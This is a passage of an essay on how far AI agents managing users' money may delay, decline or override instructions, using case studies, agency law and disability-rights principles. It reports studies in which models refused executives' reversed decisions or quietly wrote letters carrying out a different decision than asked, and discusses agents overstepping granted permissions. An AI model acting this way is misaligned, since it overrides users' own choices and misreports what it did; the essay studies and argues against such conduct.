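The usual answer is that the March instruction expresses Denise's lasting values, while the Friday demand comes from an illness. Many people with bipolar disorder see it this way. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list, which asked whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to be binding even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents with the disorder, 77%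 said yes. Among the 463 supporters whose written reasons were analysed, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote that she already gives staff permission to detain her if necessary, and that this "gives back the power to me."

The survey was about treatment, not spending, and only 5.6% of the people invited completed it, so the true level of support could be quite different. Still, people who would accept detention in hospital might well accept a three-day wait for a kiln, which is a much smaller imposition.

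A minority rejected the idea, for good reasons. Of the 65 opponents who explained themselves, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and was far more destructive when depressed. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Others pointed out that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan.

The argument from settled values has a problem because everybody changes their mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, because he no longer believes what he believed at twenty-five. He isn't ill or deceived. If settled values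 at the time of signing were enough, his wife should refuse him for the rest of his life. Many readers will feel that she made her promise to someone who no longer exists, and that the man her husband has become also has a claim.

Denise has a stronger case for binding herself than the Russian does because she has been through this before. She became ill, recovered, and afterwards wished that someone had slowed her down. She agrees with the instruction when she writes it and will agree with it again when she is paying off the kiln; she disagrees only for a few weeks in between. The Russian has no such evidence about his later self, since he has never been middle-aged. The argument for binding oneself is therefore strongest when the person knows the later state from experience, expects to come out of it, and has looked back on it with regret.

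A month after each delay, the agent could ask Denise whether she is glad it waited. If she says no twice in a row while she is well, the rule has lost most of its justification, and the agent should suggest dropping it.

### Who decides that the signs have appeared

Somebody has to decide when Denise's rule applies. If it applied whenever she "seemed manic", the agent would be diagnosing her, and the company that built the agent would control how readily it judged her manic. A doctor would judge better but can't examine her before every purchase.

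In its General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports planning in advance, but holds that the person should decide when a directive takes effect and when it stops, and should write this into the text. A finding that the person lacks mental capacity should not be the trigger, so a springing power of attorney that waits for a doctor's certificate of incapacity fails this standard. Denise's rule seems to meet it, because the agent counts dollars and late nights and makes no finding about her mind. She can check the count herself on Friday morning.

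But the same comment requires respect for a person's decisions at all times, "including in crisis situations". It describes advance plans as a way for people to have their wishes followed when they may be unable to communicate them. Denise can communicate, and she wants the kiln now. The comment doesn't explain whether to respect that decision or her earlier instruction. On a strict reading, she could choose the day her instruction starts but could also end it by objecting, so it would be useless in the one situation she wrote it for.

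Most respondents in the British survey would reject the committee's premise. Gergel and colleagues found that both supporters and opponents generally assumed that a directive should apply because the person's ability to decide about treatment was impaired. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes binding people with that condition, who are probably still legally competent when the contract takes effect.

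Requiring impaired capacity makes sense for compulsory treatment, because a mistake could put a competent person in hospital against her will. Denise's countable signs are the better choice for a three-day delay. They will sometimes appear when she is well, but a capacity test would also sometimes be wrong, would take longer, and would require her to show that she has capacity before buying a kiln.

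### Three rules for cancelling

| When the user can cancel | Example | Where it helps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | A warning the user can dismiss | She has forgotten her own plan | She cancels just when she needs it |
| After a wait | Monzo's gambling block | The urge passes before the wait ends | She may need the money sooner |
| Only if someone else agrees | Parfit's Russian | The episode outlasts any short wait | The other person gains power over her |

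An instruction that Denise can cancel at once is little more than a reminder. A reminder is enough for many people. Someone who has told the agent to question takeaway orders above $40 may need only one reminder, and can say "not tonight". But a reminder would do little for Denise in May, when she remembers the rule but thinks it no longer applies to her.

A waiting period is harder to get past, and people with experience of gambling often want a long one. In research described in the University of Bristol's *Bank card gambling blockers*, nearly 60% of respondents with this experience thought a bank should make customers wait more than 48 hours to remove a block. Barclays has since introduced a 72-hour wait.

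According to the *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025), first-time registrants who want to leave BetStop early must stay on the register for three months, then discuss leaving with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, and sign a formal declaration that they have done so. BetStop then notifies any support person the registrant has named, and removes the registrant seven days later. Someone who signed up for life can therefore be betting again in a little over three months. Only about 2% of users have cancelled early, but campaigners think cancelling is too easy, and Eccles recommends considering stronger proof that the conversation took place.

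The support person a BetStop user names learns of a cancellation but can't prevent it. Users who have named one are less likely to cancel and more likely to have chosen a lifetime ban (70%, against 56% of other users). People who tell a friend about their gambling may be more determined to begin with, so this doesn't show that having a support person causes the difference. Only about one user in ten has named one. Among those who knew they could and chose not to, 45% considered gambling a private matter and 30% were too embarrassed to ask. An agent that required users to name a support person would lose many of the people it could help.

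Requiring another person's agreement to cancel the rule goes much further. If Graham could keep it in force for as long as he liked, his decision would replace Denise's, and she would have made him her private guardian with no judge, bond or yearly accounts. He might also die, move abroad or come to enjoy having her ask his permission. One opponent in the British survey described a very controlling family and feared being committed to a directive forever.

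Denise's rule avoids this by letting Graham shorten the wait but not lengthen it. If he is unreachable or unkind, the wait still ends on Sunday night. An agent that handles all of someone's spending should normally work this way, and 72 hours is probably near the longest wait it should impose, because a general rule will eventually block a purchase that can't wait. A rule that covers only gambling can reasonably last far longer, since someone wrongly kept from a betting site for six months loses very little.

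## When an AI agent may say no: the argument and four hard cases

Denise's agent may keep her waiting for a kiln because she told it to. Most users will never write such an instruction, but their agents will still receive orders that look disastrous. The best argument for limiting an agent to a supporter's role in these cases has four premises:

1. The agent's authority over the user's money comes from the user, who can withdraw it.
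2. If the agent overrides the user's present instruction, it puts its own judgement in place of the user's.
3. Nobody may do that to an adult without at least a fair process, run by someone independent and open to appeal. On the UN committee's stricter view, nobody may do it at all.
4. An AI agent and its provider cannot supply such a process.

The agent may therefore explain, warn and decline, but it may not override the user. Declining is acceptable because the user can still pay another way. The agent may also delay a payment if the law requires it or if the user has agreed to the delay, since an agreed delay carries out the user's own earlier decision.

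### Where the agent's authority comes from

US law on people who act for others supports the first premise. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes rules that American courts often follow. Under these rules, someone who acts for another person (the *principal*) works under the principal's control and must follow their lawful instructions. The principal can almost always end the arrangement by saying so, even after promising not to. Under that rule, Denise could dismiss her agent on Thursday night, despite what she wrote about waiting 72 hours.

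*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries are substitutes, who serve a person's best interests. An agent has to interpret each instruction by what the principal wants at the time. If an AI agent blocks Ruth's payment for her own good, it has taken on a guardian's job without anyone appointing it.

Software fits these rules imperfectly. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that human agents agree to the role and can be liable for exceeding it. If you authorise someone to spend $100 on overnight post and they spend $150, they may owe you the extra $50. An AI agent can't owe anyone money, which is a reason to give it less freedom than a human agent.

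Obedience need not make an agent an accomplice, because the Restatement's rule covers only lawful instructions. A human agent can also resign, which takes effect once the principal knows, and declining a payment is like resigning from one task. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests that an agent with a duty of loyalty could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts but still give an adult information about vaping. A similar line would work for money. The agent should decline a payment that probably goes to a fraudster, but make one that is merely foolish. If it could refuse foolish payments too, a provider could call almost any refusal a matter of conscience.

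Other people may also have a claim on the money. Suppose Dan tells his agent on the first of the month to bet $2,600 on a football match. He needs $1,800 of that for rent and $800 for food for himself and his two children. Mill's defence of liberty doesn't cover this bet, because the children would suffer if Dan lost. The agent may decline to place the bet, but Dan can still place it on his phone. The agent would have to lock him out of his own account to prevent that.

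The children's claim is real and justifies the agent's refusal, but a family court is better suited than the agent to settle what Dan owes. The court can hear from the children's mother, find out whether a grandmother already pays the rent, and order regular support from his wages, while the agent sees only his account. If Dan and his partner share the account and both instruct the agent, they can agree in advance that any payment above $500 needs approval from both.

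### Guessing what the user really wants

*Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) finds it easier to justify protecting what a person herself values than imposing values from outside. So if Ruth has always valued thrift, an agent that overrides her and stops her bingo might seem to be carrying out her judgement instead of replacing it. But the paper also sees a crucial difference between a person who could recognise the authority of her supposed true self and one who could not. If Ruth could recognise it, the agent can usually just remind her that she values thrift. Otherwise, the agent is relying on a theory about her that she rejects.

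Ruth would have a complaint even if the theory were right. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others pursue their good, much as they control the use of their property. For example, a neighbour who repaints your front door without asking has wronged you, even if you would have chosen the same colour.

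AI models already make guesses of this kind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a senior employee's removal with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement carrying out the new decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times. The executive never explained the change of mind, which may have made refusals more likely.

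In Yang's other scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one saying the plan to go public was only paused or postponed. An agent that sent the roofer $900 because Ruth had always been careful would likewise be substituting a different decision for hers. This override is worse than an open block because Ruth may not notice it.

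### Users with no other way to pay

When a user can pay only through the agent, declining a payment has the same effect as overriding the user's decision. Many users may end up in this position, because people lose skills they don't use. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites a study in which financial professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Ruth has had far less practice than these professionals.

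Part of the answer is to make sure Ruth can still make payments without the agent. The agent could ask her to pay one bill a month through her bank's app or by phone, so that she remembers how. When it declines a payment, it could also connect her to someone at the bank who can take the instruction.

Sometimes neither will work before a deadline. If the payment is lawful and only unwise, the agent should warn Ruth and make it, because refusing would override her decision. If the payment looks fraudulent, the agent shouldn't help the fraudster, but it also has no right to block Ruth. The least bad solution is for the agent to send the bank her instruction and its own reasons for concern, with her knowledge. The bank may then hold the payment, but under rules that the agent's provider didn't write.

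### Ruin before anyone can appeal

A hearing next month won't recover money wired today. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein attributes the objection to people who favour coercion: "Do you want people lying in ditches?" Nobody expects a bystander to arrange an appeal before grabbing a glass of poison from someone about to drink it by mistake.

But a fair process can begin after an emergency measure, as when a judge appoints an emergency conservator without first notifying the person affected. The third premise requires someone independent to review the decision, which can happen soon afterward.

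Blocking a payment can also ruin people. Suppose a buyer has put down $30,000 on a house and must send the remaining $270,000 by noon. The agent thinks the title company's bank details look wrong and blocks every way of sending the money. If the details are genuine, the buyer may lose both the house and the deposit.

Some people, nobody knows how many, will still lose everything when an agent with more power would have saved them. The strongest reason to accept that loss is that a bad payment ruins one household, while a faulty update to an agent that can block payments could shut millions of people out of their accounts in an afternoon. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and warns that large-scale AI nudging could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". That sounds exaggerated for a roofer's bill, but a company that writes millions of warnings has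 a lot of influence even if it never blocks anything.

*Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) raises a different objection to the committee's absolute ban on substitution. Barclay argues that deciding for people with profound lifelong cognitive disabilities sometimes expresses more respect than supported decision-making does, whereas supporters of the ban, on Barclay's account, regard substitute decision-making as indefensible paternalism. If Barclay is right, the third premise is easier to defend in its moderate form, which permits substitution after a fair process. The conclusion about agents stays the same, because very few people in that group will have set up an AI agent themselves.

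### Does a disability-rights model fit ordinary consumers?

It may seem melodramatic to protect users of AI agents with principles that disabled people developed to get out of institutions. Most of these users have never had to defend their right to make a contract. If their agent blocks a payment, they can complain or switch to another product. They also put up with spam filters, card limits and fraud checks that overrule them every week.

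The objection is partly right. Article 12 requires states to provide disabled people with support, and nothing similar requires a company to help every customer understand a car loan. Ordinary customers can also agree to filters and limits for convenience. But the core of the argument doesn't depend on disability. It would be strange if a court needed clear and convincing evidence to take away Ruth's control of her savings, but an app needed only its terms of service to do the same to someone whose abilities nobody had questioned.

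*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, criticises assistants that treat autonomy as simply following prompts. It cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety. The criticism is fair to an agent that pays the roofer without comment, but a good supporter wouldn't do that either. The paper also warns that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist, so even an agent that cared only about Ruth's well-being would have reason not to take over.

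### Why the provider can't be the judge

The fourth premise depends on how companies behave. A provider could pay for an appeals panel that answers within an hour, publishes its decisions and compensates users the agent wrongly blocked. Such a panel would be quicker than any court, and in some ways fairer than an appeal to Singapore's Commissioner of Police.

But the provider would still choose the panel, pay it and write its rules. The provider would also have money at stake, either because it had to refund users who were scammed or because it earned fees on what users did instead. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives another example of divided loyalty, in which agents use confidential information for marketing or to train new models that the user never asked for.

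AI agents don't reliably serve their users either. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested how well 17 open-weight models represented fictional users on a platform whose aims differed from the users' aims. The models had the most trouble with the platform's requests for data and the users' consent rules. A simple rule-based agent did better, and neither a checklist nor a firewall closed more than a small part of the gap. If an agent struggles to follow a user's consent rules, nobody should trust it to decide when her consent no longer matters. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, which suggests users don't have to choose between a loyal agent and an unobtrusive one.

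A legislature could make the fourth premise false by creating an independent body with published rules, quick hearings and an appeal to a court. Someone who holds the moderate view of substitution could then accept an override that this body had approved, though someone who agrees with the UN committee still could not.

### How people react when an assistant oversteps

People seem happy for an assistant to steer them but not to take over. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), a field study with 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios, found that participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions. Oddly, they didn't always see those actions as reducing their autonomy. In *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), a study of 272 people, participants most often chose to delegate part of a task.

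Most everyday scenarios put much less at stake than someone's life savings, and people are more careful with money. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were willing to let an agent search for information and handle routine steps, but not make financial transactions, because they feared it would overspend.

However, users may not object when an agent does overstep. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an experiment in which 137 people tried to buy a T-shirt from an online shop. For some, a budget app interfered by nudging them or by openly or covertly restricting the purchase. The study found evidence that people struggle to resist as they normally would when an AI system is highly paternalistic. A provider therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that its users are content.

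Yang's experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In it, 360 American adults imagined that they had put $10,000 into a startup and had worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's scripted replies differed between groups.

| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
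|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier reasons | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned it using their own top reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that kept the investment in place. Eleven of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely than those who got the right letter to think the assistant had questioned their decision. They could read the full letter before sending it, but could respond only through fixed buttons, and no real money was involved.

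The experiment also suggests that even gentle methods can deter users. In the groups where the assistant resisted or asked a question, participants could get the cancellation by repeating their instruction, yet many never sent a cancellation letter. Some had changed their minds, but others may have given up. Even asking permission to offer an opinion cut the share who sent a letter by more than 27 percentage points. An agent should save its questions for payments that are large or hard to reverse.

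People don't mind every refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) asked participants about AI refusals in general. They agreed more strongly that they felt reassured when an AI acknowledged its limits instead of guessing (an average of 3.7) than that refusals frustrated them (3.4). These were refusals to answer questions, and people may be less forgiving of an agent that refuses to pay their rent when it is due.

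People would also rather have AI check compliance with moral rules than make moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people gave AI an average preference score of 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. Many of those who favoured it as a checker mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, but that may not hold for a product whose provider earns a commission.

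### A $40,000 wire to an online partner

Frank is 68 and has $62,000 in savings. His pension is $2,300 a month and he spends $2,900, so he draws $600 a month from his savings, which would last about eight and a half years. For seven months he has been writing to Elise, whom he has never met, and he has already sent her $6,500. Now he tells his agent to wire her $40,000, which she says will release an inheritance. The remaining $22,000 would last about three years.

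The agent should show Frank these figures, explain why it doubts Elise, and suggest a video call and a talk with a friend. Current models may be good at some of this. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models had a pass rate of 93.3% on encouraging people to set protective boundaries and confide in someone they trust, but only 23.3% on avoiding replies that could encourage social isolation. That is a serious weakness in an adviser to a lonely man. If Frank still wants to pay, the agent should decline, because the money would probably go to a criminal, and should tell him he can take the request to his bank.

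A human supporter would do much the same and could sit beside him during the video call. A conservator would refuse the wire, but Frank doesn't have one, and a court wouldn't appoint one just because he believed a skilled liar. His bank could phone him and, in some states, hold the wire for weeks.

If the agent tips off the bank without telling Frank, and expects the bank to freeze his account, it is arranging for someone else to override his decision. It would be better to ask every user at the start whether the agent may alert their bank to suspected fraud. Many would probably agree while calm, and the alert would then follow an advance instruction.

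Frank's case is hard for the argument because the agent is very likely right. If 95 of every 100 wires like this one went to fraudsters, blocking them all would save $3.8 million and wrongly stop five people from sending a total of $200,000. An agent would be wrong much more often when guessing who has dementia. Odds this good are a strong reason to let banks hold such wires, with time limits and an appeal. But a hold eventually ends, and if Frank is still in love a month later, he can walk into the branch and lose the $40,000. Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept that an agent that could have locked him out will have let this happen.

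### Sixty per cent of savings to a religious community

Teresa is a 54-year-old bookkeeper with $85,000 in savings. She has worshipped with a religious community for six years and plans to move in next spring. She tells her agent to give the community 60% of her savings, or $51,000. If she later left without a job, the remaining $34,000 would support her for less than fourteen months at $2,500 a month, compared with nearly three years on her full savings.

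A supporter would ask whether the community returns gifts to people who leave, and whether Teresa would rather give $17,000 a year for three years. If she wanted to give it all now, the supporter would help her do it. A conservator under the 2017 act would need a judge's approval. In British Columbia, a representative acting for someone with a taxable income of $48,000 could give at most $1,440 a year to charity, and Teresa wants to give about 35 times that. Her bank would normally send the money, perhaps after a routine fraud check.

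The agent should tell Teresa once what the gift would leave her with, ask the supporter's questions, and then pay. It should treat the gift as it would a $51,000 gift to her old university. If it would make only one of the two gifts, the provider is deciding what she does with her money based on its opinion of her religion.

The agent's warning hasn't failed if she gives the money anyway. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, sensibly count a choice as the user's own if the user weighed the AI's input and decided deliberately, even if the result was poor.

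Undue influence leaves few traces in a bank account. An elder may have chosen the sum, stood beside Teresa while she typed, and told her that hesitation was a sin. The agent can ask whose idea the amount was and whether anyone wants her to keep it secret, and it can offer to ask again tomorrow when she is alone. If she answers cheerfully that the idea was hers, the agent has no good grounds to decline, although a frightened woman might give the same answer. Unlike a court, the agent can't call the elder as a witness. It has only Teresa's word, so it will sometimes help to send money that she didn't freely choose to give.

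### Yes in the morning, no in the evening

George is 81 and has dementia. Two years ago he promised by email to pay for his granddaughter Amy's nursing course, which costs $15,000 in three equal instalments. He has $48,000 in savings. On Monday morning he tells his agent to pay the first $5,000, due in two weeks. That evening he tells it to pay nobody because, he says, his family is robbing him. Over six days he says yes on five mornings and one evening.

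If the agent always follows the latest instruction, whether it pays for Amy's education depends on what time of day the college sends its bill. The second premise assumes that the user has one current instruction to override, but George has two that keep replacing each other.

Agency law helps a little. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person can do through an agent whatever they have the capacity to do themselves. When the person loses the capacity to do something, the agent loses the authority to do it too, but only after learning that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. A human agent could therefore keep paying George's electricity bill without much worry, but might hesitate over a $15,000 gift.

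A supporter would talk to George in the morning, show him his email, and suggest paying only the first instalment. That would leave $43,000 and let him reconsider the other two. IMPACT Collaboratory's *Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy* (2020) summarises a paper arguing that support suits people with changing abilities better than guardianship does. In *Supported Decision-Making*, Whitlatch and Diller recommend using a person's life history as a guide when their present wishes are hard to determine. George's history might include whether he paid for his own children's studies. A conservator would look at the same history and ask a judge to approve the gift. A bank would usually act on the last instruction it received, unless its staff suspected that Amy was exploiting George.

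The agent should ask George at his best time of day, ideally with a supporter who isn't Amy or one of her parents. It should leave the money where it is until he gives a steady answer, because he can make the payment later but may not be able to get it back.

But by preferring the mornings, the agent is treating George's evening decisions as less competent, which comes close to a capacity test it has no authority to carry out. It can defend asking in the morning, since any good supporter would do the same. Ignoring a clear refusal at 6 p.m. on the day the money is due is much harder to defend. The agent should then tell George and his supporter that his instructions conflict, and let a person take responsibility for asking the college for more time. If George has no supporter, Amy could lose her place because of the agent's caution.

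### A user who stops answering

Nadia, a 46-year-old freelance translator, lives alone. Her agent has permission to use her checking account to pay her regular bills, which are $1,450 a month for rent and $690 for insurance and utilities. On 3 March, after the month's bills have been paid, she stops answering. The account holds $3,200 and receives no more income. Paying April's bills will leave $1,060, which is $1,080 less than May's bills. Nadia also has $12,000 in a savings account that the agent can reach but has no permission to use.

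She has given no instruction for the agent to override, so the argument barely applies to her savings. Moving $1,080 would cost her about $3.60 a month in interest at 4%, while she could eventually lose the flat if the rent goes unpaid. A human agent might rely on *implied authority*, which Riedl and Desai explain as the power to do what the agent reasonably understands a task to require. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the gradual spread of a permission into broader activities as a type of failure. One transfer to cover May's rent is easy to defend, but by the sixth the agent would be running Nadia's finances without her. If she has died, it may be spending her heirs' money.

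Unpaid rent can lead not only to a late fee but to guardianship or conservatorship. Whitlatch and Diller describe Dolores, an older woman in Washington, D.C., who fell behind on her rent in 2015. Her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed a guardian or conservator for her. She agreed, found the arrangement much more restrictive than she had expected, and got out of it in October 2018.

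A human supporter would have knocked on Nadia's door in the first week, which is the most useful thing anyone could do. The agent can't do that, but it can call the contact she named or, if she named nobody, ask the police to check on her without mentioning her finances. Her bank would make scheduled payments until the checking account was empty, and probably wouldn't ask why she had gone quiet. A court could appoint an emergency conservator, but only after somebody noticed that she needed one and filed a petition.

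The agent would avoid most of this difficulty by asking Nadia when she signs up, "If I can't reach you for ten days, whom should I call, and what may I pay from your savings?" If she never answers, the agent should cover May's shortfall, record why, and leave the rest of her savings alone until someone has found her.
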